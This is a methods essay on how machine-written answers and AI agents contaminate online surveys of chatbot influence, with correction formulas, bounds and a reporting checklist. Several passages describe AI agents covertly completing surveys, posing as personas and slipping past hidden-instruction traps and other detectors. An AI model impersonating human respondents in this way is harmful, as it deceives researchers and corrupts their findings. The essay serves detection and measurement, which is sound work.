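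It is much safer to screen people using information collected before they are assigned to a group, even if the researcher uses it later. In *Just the Facts*, the largest exclusion was of 1,828 people who hadn't described a conspiracy belief. Removing them didn't make the groups unequal, because they had given their answers before treatment, but it does mean the results apply only to people who hold such beliefs.

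Early screening can't identify someone who starts using AI later, and its usefulness depends on the quality of the check. Costello and Rabb's team put a hidden instruction for language models near the start of both surveys, and it flagged 3 people in the Trump experiment and 10 in the Kirk experiment. These low numbers are only mildly reassuring, since hidden instructions caught none of the commercial agents that Rilla and colleagues tested.

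Researchers should therefore keep checking for machine-written answers after assigning people to groups, using the same rules in every group. They should use these later checks to test the result, not to decide whom to include in the sample. They should report the result with and without the flagged answers, along with the share flagged in each group. If the shares differ, the treatment may have changed how people answer, and either version of the result could be biased.

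### Outcomes that are harder to delegate

Another way to reduce the problem is to measure something that a chatbot can't easily supply. Written opinions are the easiest outcome to delegate, and they can mislead even when people write them unaided. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of argument changed beliefs substantially, but only the arguments against the theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote. A researcher who looked only at the posts would have concluded that AI can hardly promote conspiracy theories.

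Spoken answers are harder to delegate to AI, especially in a live conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) shows that people from an online panel will speak in an experiment. Of its 616 Prolific participants, the control group recorded a short statement of their views and the others had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o. A recording alone doesn't prove much, because a participant can read a chatbot's answer aloud. An interviewer can make this difficult by asking an unexpected follow-up question, but 300 calls of 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. People may also hide an embarrassing belief from a live interviewer.

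Choices with real stakes show whether people will act on a stated belief. One referee for the voter experiments complained that the researchers hadn't measured real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. The original conspiracy experiments did ask what people intended to do, and the treatment made them more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory, but people can state an intention without having to act on it.

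A researcher could measure belief in machine consciousness by giving each participant $5 and letting them donate any part of it to research on the welfare of AI systems. With 1,200 participants, this would cost $6,000. But donations also depend on generosity and income, and someone who thinks chatbots are conscious may still prefer to give money to people. A participant could also ask a chatbot for advice on how much to donate, and anyone using an AI agent to complete the study for profit would presumably keep the money, which the researcher could mistake for disbelief.

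Delayed re-interviews separate participants' answers from their session with the chatbot. Someone who was only being polite to the researchers has less reason to keep it up two months later. Participants can still use AI after the delay, so the later interview should also be spoken if possible. The main weakness of delayed re-interviews is that participants drop out. In the original conspiracy experiment, 14% of participants missed the follow-up. Assuming their beliefs had returned to where they started, the effect was still 12.7 points. Only 57% of participants in the Trump experiment took its follow-up survey.

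A researcher can also ask a friend or relative whether the participant's views have changed. The participant can't use a chatbot to write these answers, though the friend could. The researcher would have to recruit and pay a second person for every participant, and would lose people who have nobody to nominate, who may be among the heaviest users of companion chatbots. Friends know only the views that the participant has shared with them. They may also expect a change because they know the participant has spent a month talking to a chatbot. Their reports are more useful for measuring visible behaviour, such as apologising to a chatbot, than private beliefs.

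### A design for studying belief in machine consciousness

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a month of chatbot use changes how likely people think it is that chatbots are conscious. She could run the study in this order.

1. **Learn the machine's answer.** She puts her questions to the main chatbots many times. They will probably deny being conscious, which creates a particular difficulty. The median American in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues gave only a 5% probability that AI systems already had subjective experience, so a chatbot's denial would look like an ordinary human answer.

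2. **Recruit infrequent users.** She uses a panel that verifies identity and chooses people who rarely use chatbots, so that the control group has little use to give up. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and first and last ratings correlate at 0.7, she needs about 310 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect. She aims for 400 in each of three groups, to allow for people who quit.

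3. **Measure belief and screen.** Participants rate the probability before they write anything. As in *The AI's Poker Face*, she places the question among others on unrelated subjects to hide what she is interested in. Participants then answer an open question while the page records typing and pasting, and take a trap question written for this study. She removes anyone who clearly fails.

4. **Wait a week.** Participants complete a second short survey, and only those who return go on to the next step. This loses many of the people who would otherwise have quit after assignment.

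5. **Assign the groups at random.** One group talks freely with a chatbot for ten minutes a day. Another uses the same chatbot for the same time, but only for practical tasks such as planning meals. The last group plays word games.

6. **Record what people do.** The study provides the chatbot, so she has complete logs for both chatbot groups. Every week she asks all three groups how much they used other chatbots. She analyses people in the group she assigned them to, even if they skipped days.

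7. **Repeat the survey.** It has the same questions and checks as the first one, along with a short request not to use AI. She flags suspicious answers but doesn't delete them.

8. **Call a random 100 people from each group.** The interviewer doesn't know which group a person is in. The participant gives a rating aloud, explains it, answers a follow-up question and decides what to do with the $5.

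9. **Call the same people again after two months.**

The practical-task group addresses the problem with new habits. Comparing free conversation with word games measures the full effect of using a chatbot, but the two groups may differ in how many people use one to answer. People in the two chatbot groups should be about equally used to having a chatbot at hand, so a difference between them is harder to attribute to contamination. But this comparison shows only what free conversation adds to practical use. *DeliberationBench* (2026) included a control condition for a similar reason. Half of the topics in that experiment concerned relations between people and chatbots, and merely talking to a chatbot could teach people something about AI.

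Asking people for a rating at the start may make them reluctant to change it, as Jakesch and colleagues feared. But people in the conspiracy experiments changed their ratings a great deal minutes after giving them, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also measured beliefs before assigning anyone to a group. Here, the initial rating makes the estimate more precise and gives the researcher a rating to use if she doubts the final one.

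She should publish her rules for flagging answers before the study starts. Her main analysis would include everyone, and she would then repeat it with flagged answers dropped or replaced by the person's initial rating. With 100 people per group, the calls can reliably detect only a difference of about 7 points, so they are too few to detect the 4-point effect. They are mainly useful for comparing what the same people say online and aloud. Suppose the free-conversation group's belief falls by 4 points online. If the people she calls from that group give much higher ratings aloud than they gave online, and the word-game players don't, she should suspect that chatbots answered the survey. If people in both groups give the same ratings aloud as online, and few answers in either group look suspicious, a real change of belief is the better explanation.

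## Correcting and bounding the estimate

Some machine-written answers will remain however carefully a researcher screens her data, and she usually can't tell which ones. She can still work out how far they could have moved her result if she knows what share of the answers machines wrote and how those machines tend to answer. If she can't find out either one, she can calculate how bad the contamination would have to be to overturn her conclusion.

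### The mixture formula

Suppose a survey asks whether respondents hold a certain belief, such as that chatbots are conscious. The share of answers that state the belief is:

q = (1 − π)h + πm

Here π is the share of answers that machines wrote, h is the rate at which the belief appears in answers people wrote themselves, and m is the rate at which it appears in the machine-written answers. The researcher observes only q.

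Suppose that 30% of heavy chatbot users and 20% of non-users hold the belief, and that machines state it 5% of the time. Machines write 15% of the heavy users' answers and 2% of the non-users' answers. The survey will then record:

- heavy users: 0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 5% = 26.25%
- non-users: 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 5% = 19.7%

The true difference of 10 points has shrunk to 6.55. Subtracting the true difference from the observed one gives a general formula for the error, with 1 marking the heavy users and 0 the non-users:

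error = π₁(m − h₁) − π₀(m − h₀)

Machine answers move each group's rate towards m by the group's machine share times the rate's distance from m. In the example, they lower the heavy users' rate by 3.75 points and the non-users' rate by 0.3 points, so the error in the difference between the groups is −3.45 points.

If both groups really hold the belief at the same rate, the error becomes (π₁ − π₀)(m − h), the same formula as for a false effect in an experiment. With both groups at 20%, the survey would show a false difference of 0.13 × (5 − 20) = −1.95 points.

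A researcher who knows π and m can undo the damage by solving the mixture formula for h:

h = (q − πm) / (1 − π)

This turns 26.25% and 19.7% back into 30% and 20%. But π has to describe the same answers as q. A respondent who has a chatbot write her open answer may still choose her own rating, so the machine share can be higher among open answers than among ratings.

### Estimating the machine share

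The share of answers that a detector flags is a poor estimate of π, because the detector misses some machine answers and flags some human ones. Doctors have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the standard correction. The flags consist of the machine answers that the detector catches and the human answers that it wrongly flags:

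flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

π = (flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a detector flags 8% of answers, catches 60% of machine answers and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The machine share is (8 − 2) / (60 − 2), or about 10.3%. In a survey with 1,000 answers, machines wrote about 103, of which the detector caught 62 and missed 41. It also wrongly flagged 18 human answers. The researcher can estimate the share without knowing which of the 80 flags are wrong.

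To compare groups, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to each group separately. If the detector flags 10.7% of heavy users and 3.16% of non-users, the machine shares are 15% and 2%. This assumes that the detector has the same error rates in both groups. If heavy users have started to write like a chatbot and the detector wrongly flags 4% of the answers they wrote themselves, their machine share is only about 12%.

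The estimate is also less certain than it looks. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that people often use the formula as if they knew the test's accuracy exactly. With 1,000 answers, the 95% interval around 10.3% would run from about 7% to 13% if the detector's rates were known exactly. But suppose the researcher estimated those rates by testing the detector on 50 machine answers, of which it caught 30, and 50 human answers, of which it flagged one. A variance formula from Rogan and Gladen's paper, which Edwards and colleagues reproduce, accounts for this extra uncertainty and gives an interval from about 3% to 17%.

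Edwards and colleagues give an example from a health survey in East Africa. A rapid test was positive for HIV in 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of it came from uncertainty about the false positive rate, because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV. A researcher with a limited budget for testing a detector should therefore spend much of it on answers known to come from humans, especially if she expects machine answers to be rare.

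A weak detector makes the estimate much noisier, because the formula divides by the gap between the share of agents it catches and the share of people it wrongly flags. Wang and colleagues' method for survey answers catches 27.7% of agents when it wrongly flags 5% of people, a gap of only 22.7 points. If agents made up 5% of 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about 6.5 points either way, even if the researcher knew both rates exactly, so she couldn't tell a survey with no agents from one with 10%.

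The formula can give an impossible estimate. If the detector flags 1% of answers and supposedly has a false positive rate of 2%, the estimated machine share is −1.7%. That can happen by chance in a small survey. In a large one, it means the false positive rate doesn't apply to these respondents, and the researcher should measure the rate again rather than round the estimate up to zero.

### When the detection rates come from the wrong text

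The formula needs accurate values for the two rates, which researchers often take from a detector's published tests. If the machine text in those tests was easier to recognise than the machine text in the study, the true positive rate will be too high and the estimated machine share too low. Suppose the 60% true positive rate comes from answers that a chatbot wrote in full, but many respondents only had a chatbot polish their drafts, and the detector catches 40% of the machine answers in the survey. The machine share is then (8 − 2) / (40 − 2), or 15.8%, instead of 10.3%.

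Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which estimates how much of the public web contains AI-generated or AI-edited text. Their main detector was a freely available model from Pangram. Some of the English test texts came from the same collection as its training data, and it detected those almost perfectly. Its true positive rate was 89.9% with these texts included and 72.5% without them. Visokay and colleagues left them out because including them would have made the estimated share about 20% too low.

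The true positive rate also depends on how people use AI. The same detector flagged 94.2% of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, while a second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 34.1%. Yet in another test, the two caught almost the same share of fully machine-written English text. A researcher who had seen only that test would not have known that Binoculars would miss most of the jointly written texts.

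False positive rates measured on test data can be just as misleading. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of Pangram's free model so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in its tests. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any web text was machine-written. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. Pangram's newer commercial detector flagged 2 of 20,100 of these pages, chosen at random, and neither was among the 1,593 that the free model had flagged. The free model's flags were therefore almost certainly mistakes.

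This kind of error makes the estimated machine share too high. In the survey example, if the false positive rate were actually 4.5% instead of 2%, the machine share would be 6.3% instead of 10.3%. The two errors can partly cancel out, but a researcher has no reason to expect them to.

Another approach estimates the machine-written share of a whole collection without flagging any individual text. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) did this for peer reviews at AI conferences. The researchers had a language model write reviews from the instructions given to human reviewers. They measured how often various words appeared in the human and machine reviews, then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched the reviews they wanted to study. They also tested the method on collections they had mixed in known proportions. A survey researcher could do the same by giving her questionnaire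 to several models, though she would also need answers she knows people wrote.

Estimating a share directly doesn't eliminate false positives. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied this method to computer-science papers to test whether models wrote a larger share of review papers than of other papers. In papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, it estimated the machine share at 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the rest. They used these figures as false positive rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula. For papers from 2023 to 2025, the corrected shares were 21.4% and 14.0%. These imply uncorrected shares of about 32% and 16%, so more than half of the apparent gap came from the method's errors. Using a single false positive rate for both groups would have left most of that false gap in place.

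Elazar and Antoniak also assumed that the method never misses machine text. If it missed 20% of that text, the corrected shares would be about 28% and 18%. The gap is probably real, because Pangram's commercial detector made no false positives on the older papers and also found a higher machine share in review papers, 20.0% compared with 11.4%.

The researcher can best estimate both rates from text that resembles the study's own answers. For the true positive rate, she can have current models answer her questionnaire, polish real drafts and complete the survey as agents. She can then calculate a separate rate for each, because the detector may catch very different shares of the three. For the false positive rate, she needs answers written under supervision by both heavy users of AI and non-users.

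### Bounds when the machine's answer is unknown

Even with a good estimate of π, a researcher can't correct her result without knowing m, but she can work out the range of human rates that fit her data. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) derives these bounds for any data in which some records are wrong.

The derivation is short for a yes/no belief. Machines can't state the belief less than 0% of the time or more than 100%, so putting m = 1 and m = 0 into the formula for h gives its lowest and highest possible values:

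(q − π) / (1 − π) ≤ h ≤ q / (1 − π)

If the lower limit is below 0 or the upper limit is above 1, the researcher replaces it with 0 or 1. In the example:

| Group | Observed rate | Machine share | Lowest human rate | Highest human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 26.25% | 15% | 13.2% | 30.9% |
| Non-users | 19.7% | 2% | 18.1% | 20.1% |

The difference could be anywhere from 13.2 − 20.1, or about −6.9 points, to 30.9 − 18.1, or about +12.8 points, so the data don't show which group holds the belief more often. The same bounds apply if the researcher knows only that the machine shares are at most 15% and 2%, because smaller shares would give narrower ranges.

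Horowitz and Manski argue that when the data contain errors of this kind, estimating bounds is more natural than producing a single figure. The bounds include some far-fetched cases. A difference of −6.9 points would require machines to state the belief every time they answered for a heavy user and never when they answered for a non-user. If machines state it at the same unknown rate in both groups, the difference lies between −4.8 and +10.8 points.

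The bounds are least useful for rare beliefs. If 3% of respondents state a belief and machines could have written 3% of the answers, the true rate among people could be zero. Horowitz and Manski call this the "identification breakdown" point. So to show that 3% of people are in love with a chatbot, a researcher needs much better evidence about how many answers were machine-written than to show that 40% trust chatbots.

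These bounds describe only people who answered for themselves. Applying them to the whole group requires assuming that people who let a chatbot answer for them are as likely to hold the belief as people who don't. Horowitz and Manski call data "contaminated" when this assumption holds and "corrupted" when it may not. The assumption is doubtful in a study of chatbot influence, because the people who let a chatbot answer for them may be the ones chatbots have influenced most.

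Without that assumption, the true rate for a whole group can be anywhere from q − π to q + π. The range is 11.25% to 41.25% for heavy users and 17.7% to 21.7% for non-users, so the difference could be anywhere from −10.45 to +23.55 percentage points.

### Narrowing the bounds by asking the machines

The researcher can narrow the bounds by giving her questionnaire to current models and recording how often they state the belief. Suppose this shows that m is between 0% and 10%. If m is the same in both groups, the true difference is:

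h₁ − h₀ = (26.25% − 0.15m) / 0.85 − (19.7% − 0.02m) / 0.98

This is about 10.8 points when m is 0% and 9.2 points when m is 10%. The range is now 9.2 to 10.8 instead of −6.9 to +12.8, so the researcher can say that heavy users hold the belief more often.

Knowing m also helps if delegators' beliefs may differ from other people's. Even if none of the heavy users who delegated held the belief and all the non-users who delegated did, the belief would still be at least 3.25 points more common among heavy users as a whole than among non-users.

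The narrow range depends on several assumptions, including that machines state the belief at the same rate in both groups. If m can be anywhere from 0% to 10% in each group separately, the range widens only slightly, to between 9.0 and 11.0 points. The error could be larger if the machines answering for heavy users behave differently from the ones the researcher tested. An ordinary chatbot may deny being conscious, but an AI agent posing as an enthusiastic chatbot user may say that chatbots are conscious to fit the character. If machines stated the belief 50% of the time when answering for heavy users and 5% of the time when answering for non-users, the true difference would be only 2.1 points.

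She should therefore test the machines as respondents would use them. She could follow the example of Rilla and colleagues, who tested nine agent set-ups with assigned personas. Free-text answers from fully commercial agents were the closest to human answers, and those from agents built entirely from freely available parts were the furthest. A value of m from one product may not hold for another, so the range should cover the results from every common set-up rather than their average.

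More runs also give a tighter bound on the set-up's true rate. If the belief is stated in none of 40 runs, the true rate could still be about 7%. If it is stated in 2 of 40, the rate could be as high as 17%, so the researcher couldn't claim that m is below 10%. If it is stated in 10 of 200, which is also 5%, the 95% interval is about 2% to 9%.

The calculation also assumes the machine shares are exact. With m at 5%, a machine share of 10% instead of 15% among heavy users would make the true difference 8.6 points, and a share of 20% would make it 11.6. With 1,000 people in each group, sampling error widens the range of 9.2 to 10.8 points to roughly 5 to 15. In this example, once the researcher has measured the machine's answer, a larger sample would help more than reducing the remaining uncertainty about that answer.

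### The machine share that would overturn a conclusion

Many researchers won't have a credible estimate of π. They can instead report a tipping point, the machine share at which their conclusion fails. Suppose the conclusion is that heavy users hold the belief more often than non-users. It fails if the true rates are equal, so the researcher puts h₀ in place of h₁ in the mixture formula for heavy users and solves for the machine share:

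tipping point = (q₁ − h₀) / (m − h₀)

The table uses the observed rates of 26.25% and 19.7%. It assumes that machines wrote 2% of the non-users' answers and that m is the same in both groups.

| How often machines state the belief | Machine share among heavy users at which the difference disappears |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 30% | 64% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 100% | 10% |

If machines state the belief 5% of the time, pasted machine answers lower the heavy users' rate, so they could have hidden part of the difference but not created it, whatever their share. Only answers that state the belief often could undermine the conclusion, such as those from bogus respondents who say yes to everything. The formula also works for these answers, although people may have written them.

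The researcher must then judge whether contamination could plausibly reach the tipping point, using estimates for the right kind of contamination. Xu and Malkin list several high estimates of AI use. One study identified about 21% of focus group participants as possible language model users, another estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarise text, and a third judged roughly 30% of open-ended answers in crowdsourced surveys to be AI-generated. All of these exceed 13%, but they concern people who had a chatbot write text for them. If the chatbot would have denied being conscious, the researcher should compare these estimates with the first row of the table, where no share is large enough.

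The fourth row is more relevant to yes-saying respondents. Kennedy and colleagues classed 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents as bogus in 2020, well below 13%. But NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites estimates that 15% to 30% of responses in market research are fraudulent. The conclusion would probably hold for a well-run panel but not for a source with that much fraud, especially since yes-saying respondents are concentrated in the heavy-user group.

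A machine share too small to erase the difference can still make the conclusion uncertain. With 1,000 people per group and m at 100%, the difference stops being statistically significant at a machine share of about 5.6% and disappears at 10%. The researcher should report both figures.

Findings of no difference also have tipping points. Suppose the belief appears in 20% of answers from both heavy users and non-users, and in 5% of machine-written answers, and that non-users wrote all their own answers. The heavy users' true rate would be 25% if machines had written a quarter of their answers, since (25 − 20) / (25 − 5) = 0.25. Ibrahim and Zaki's 5.1-point threshold for Reddit posts is a tipping point of this kind, as is Westwood's count of the fake responses needed to change the leader in a poll.

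A tipping point is useful only if the researcher says which conclusion it applies to and what she assumed about m. "Our results are robust to 10% contamination" omits both. A more useful statement would be that heavy users would still hold the belief more often unless more than 13% of their answers came from respondents who state it 80% of the time.

### What to look for in a methods section

Readers can make these calculations only if the study reports the numbers they need. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls for a minimum reporting checklist for online studies at risk of contamination, along with analyses of how contamination could change the results. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), proposes a disclosure framework, but it covers AI-enabled survey research in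 general. A study of whether chatbots change beliefs should report the following.

1. The source of the respondents, the dates, the pay and any identity checks. The study should also state what it told people about using AI and whether they could paste text.

2. The number of people each check removed and the number who quit, for each group and stage. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* does much of this. Its second experiment recruited 1,555 people. Of these, 144 failed attention and bot checks, 60 quit before random assignment and 135 quit afterwards, leaving 1,216. The supplement also shows that 7.9% of the control group quit after assignment, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% of the two groups that received warnings. It gives a single total for the attention and bot checks, though, so readers can't separate careless people from suspected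 machines.

3. The threshold, true positive rate and false positive rate of each check, with the number and kind of texts or people behind them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) usefully reports its checks one by one. Among its roughly 1,800 US participants, Prolific's authenticity check indicated no bots and reCAPTCHA flagged 15 people. But the reCAPTCHA threshold was 0.5, and the agents in Gordon's test averaged 0.69. A low number of flags is reassuring only if the check would have caught most machines.

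4. The estimated machine share in each group, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the detection rates. The study should specify whether the share refers to open answers or ratings, and whether an answer that a chatbot only polished counts as machine-written.

5. The answers that current models gave to the questionnaire, with the models' names and versions, the instructions, the dates and the number of runs.

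6. The main result before and after correction, and with and without the flagged answers. If the researcher has no good estimate of m, she should give the bounds instead of a corrected figure.

7. The tipping point for each main conclusion, and the evidence that contamination is below it.

8. For forum posts, the number of accounts as well as posts, and how the researcher separated people's words from a chatbot's. For testimonials, the number of cases with logs and the number with outside confirmation.

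9. An anonymised data file with every response, including the excluded ones, and the result of each check, so that others can apply different rules.

Few studies will have all of this. But if a study reports the rates for both groups, a reader can calculate a rough tipping point by assuming the comparison group has no machine answers and trying several values of m. For observed rates of 26.25% and 19.7% and an m of 80%, the tipping point is (26.25 − 19.7) / (80 − 19.7), or about 11%, close to the 13% in the table.
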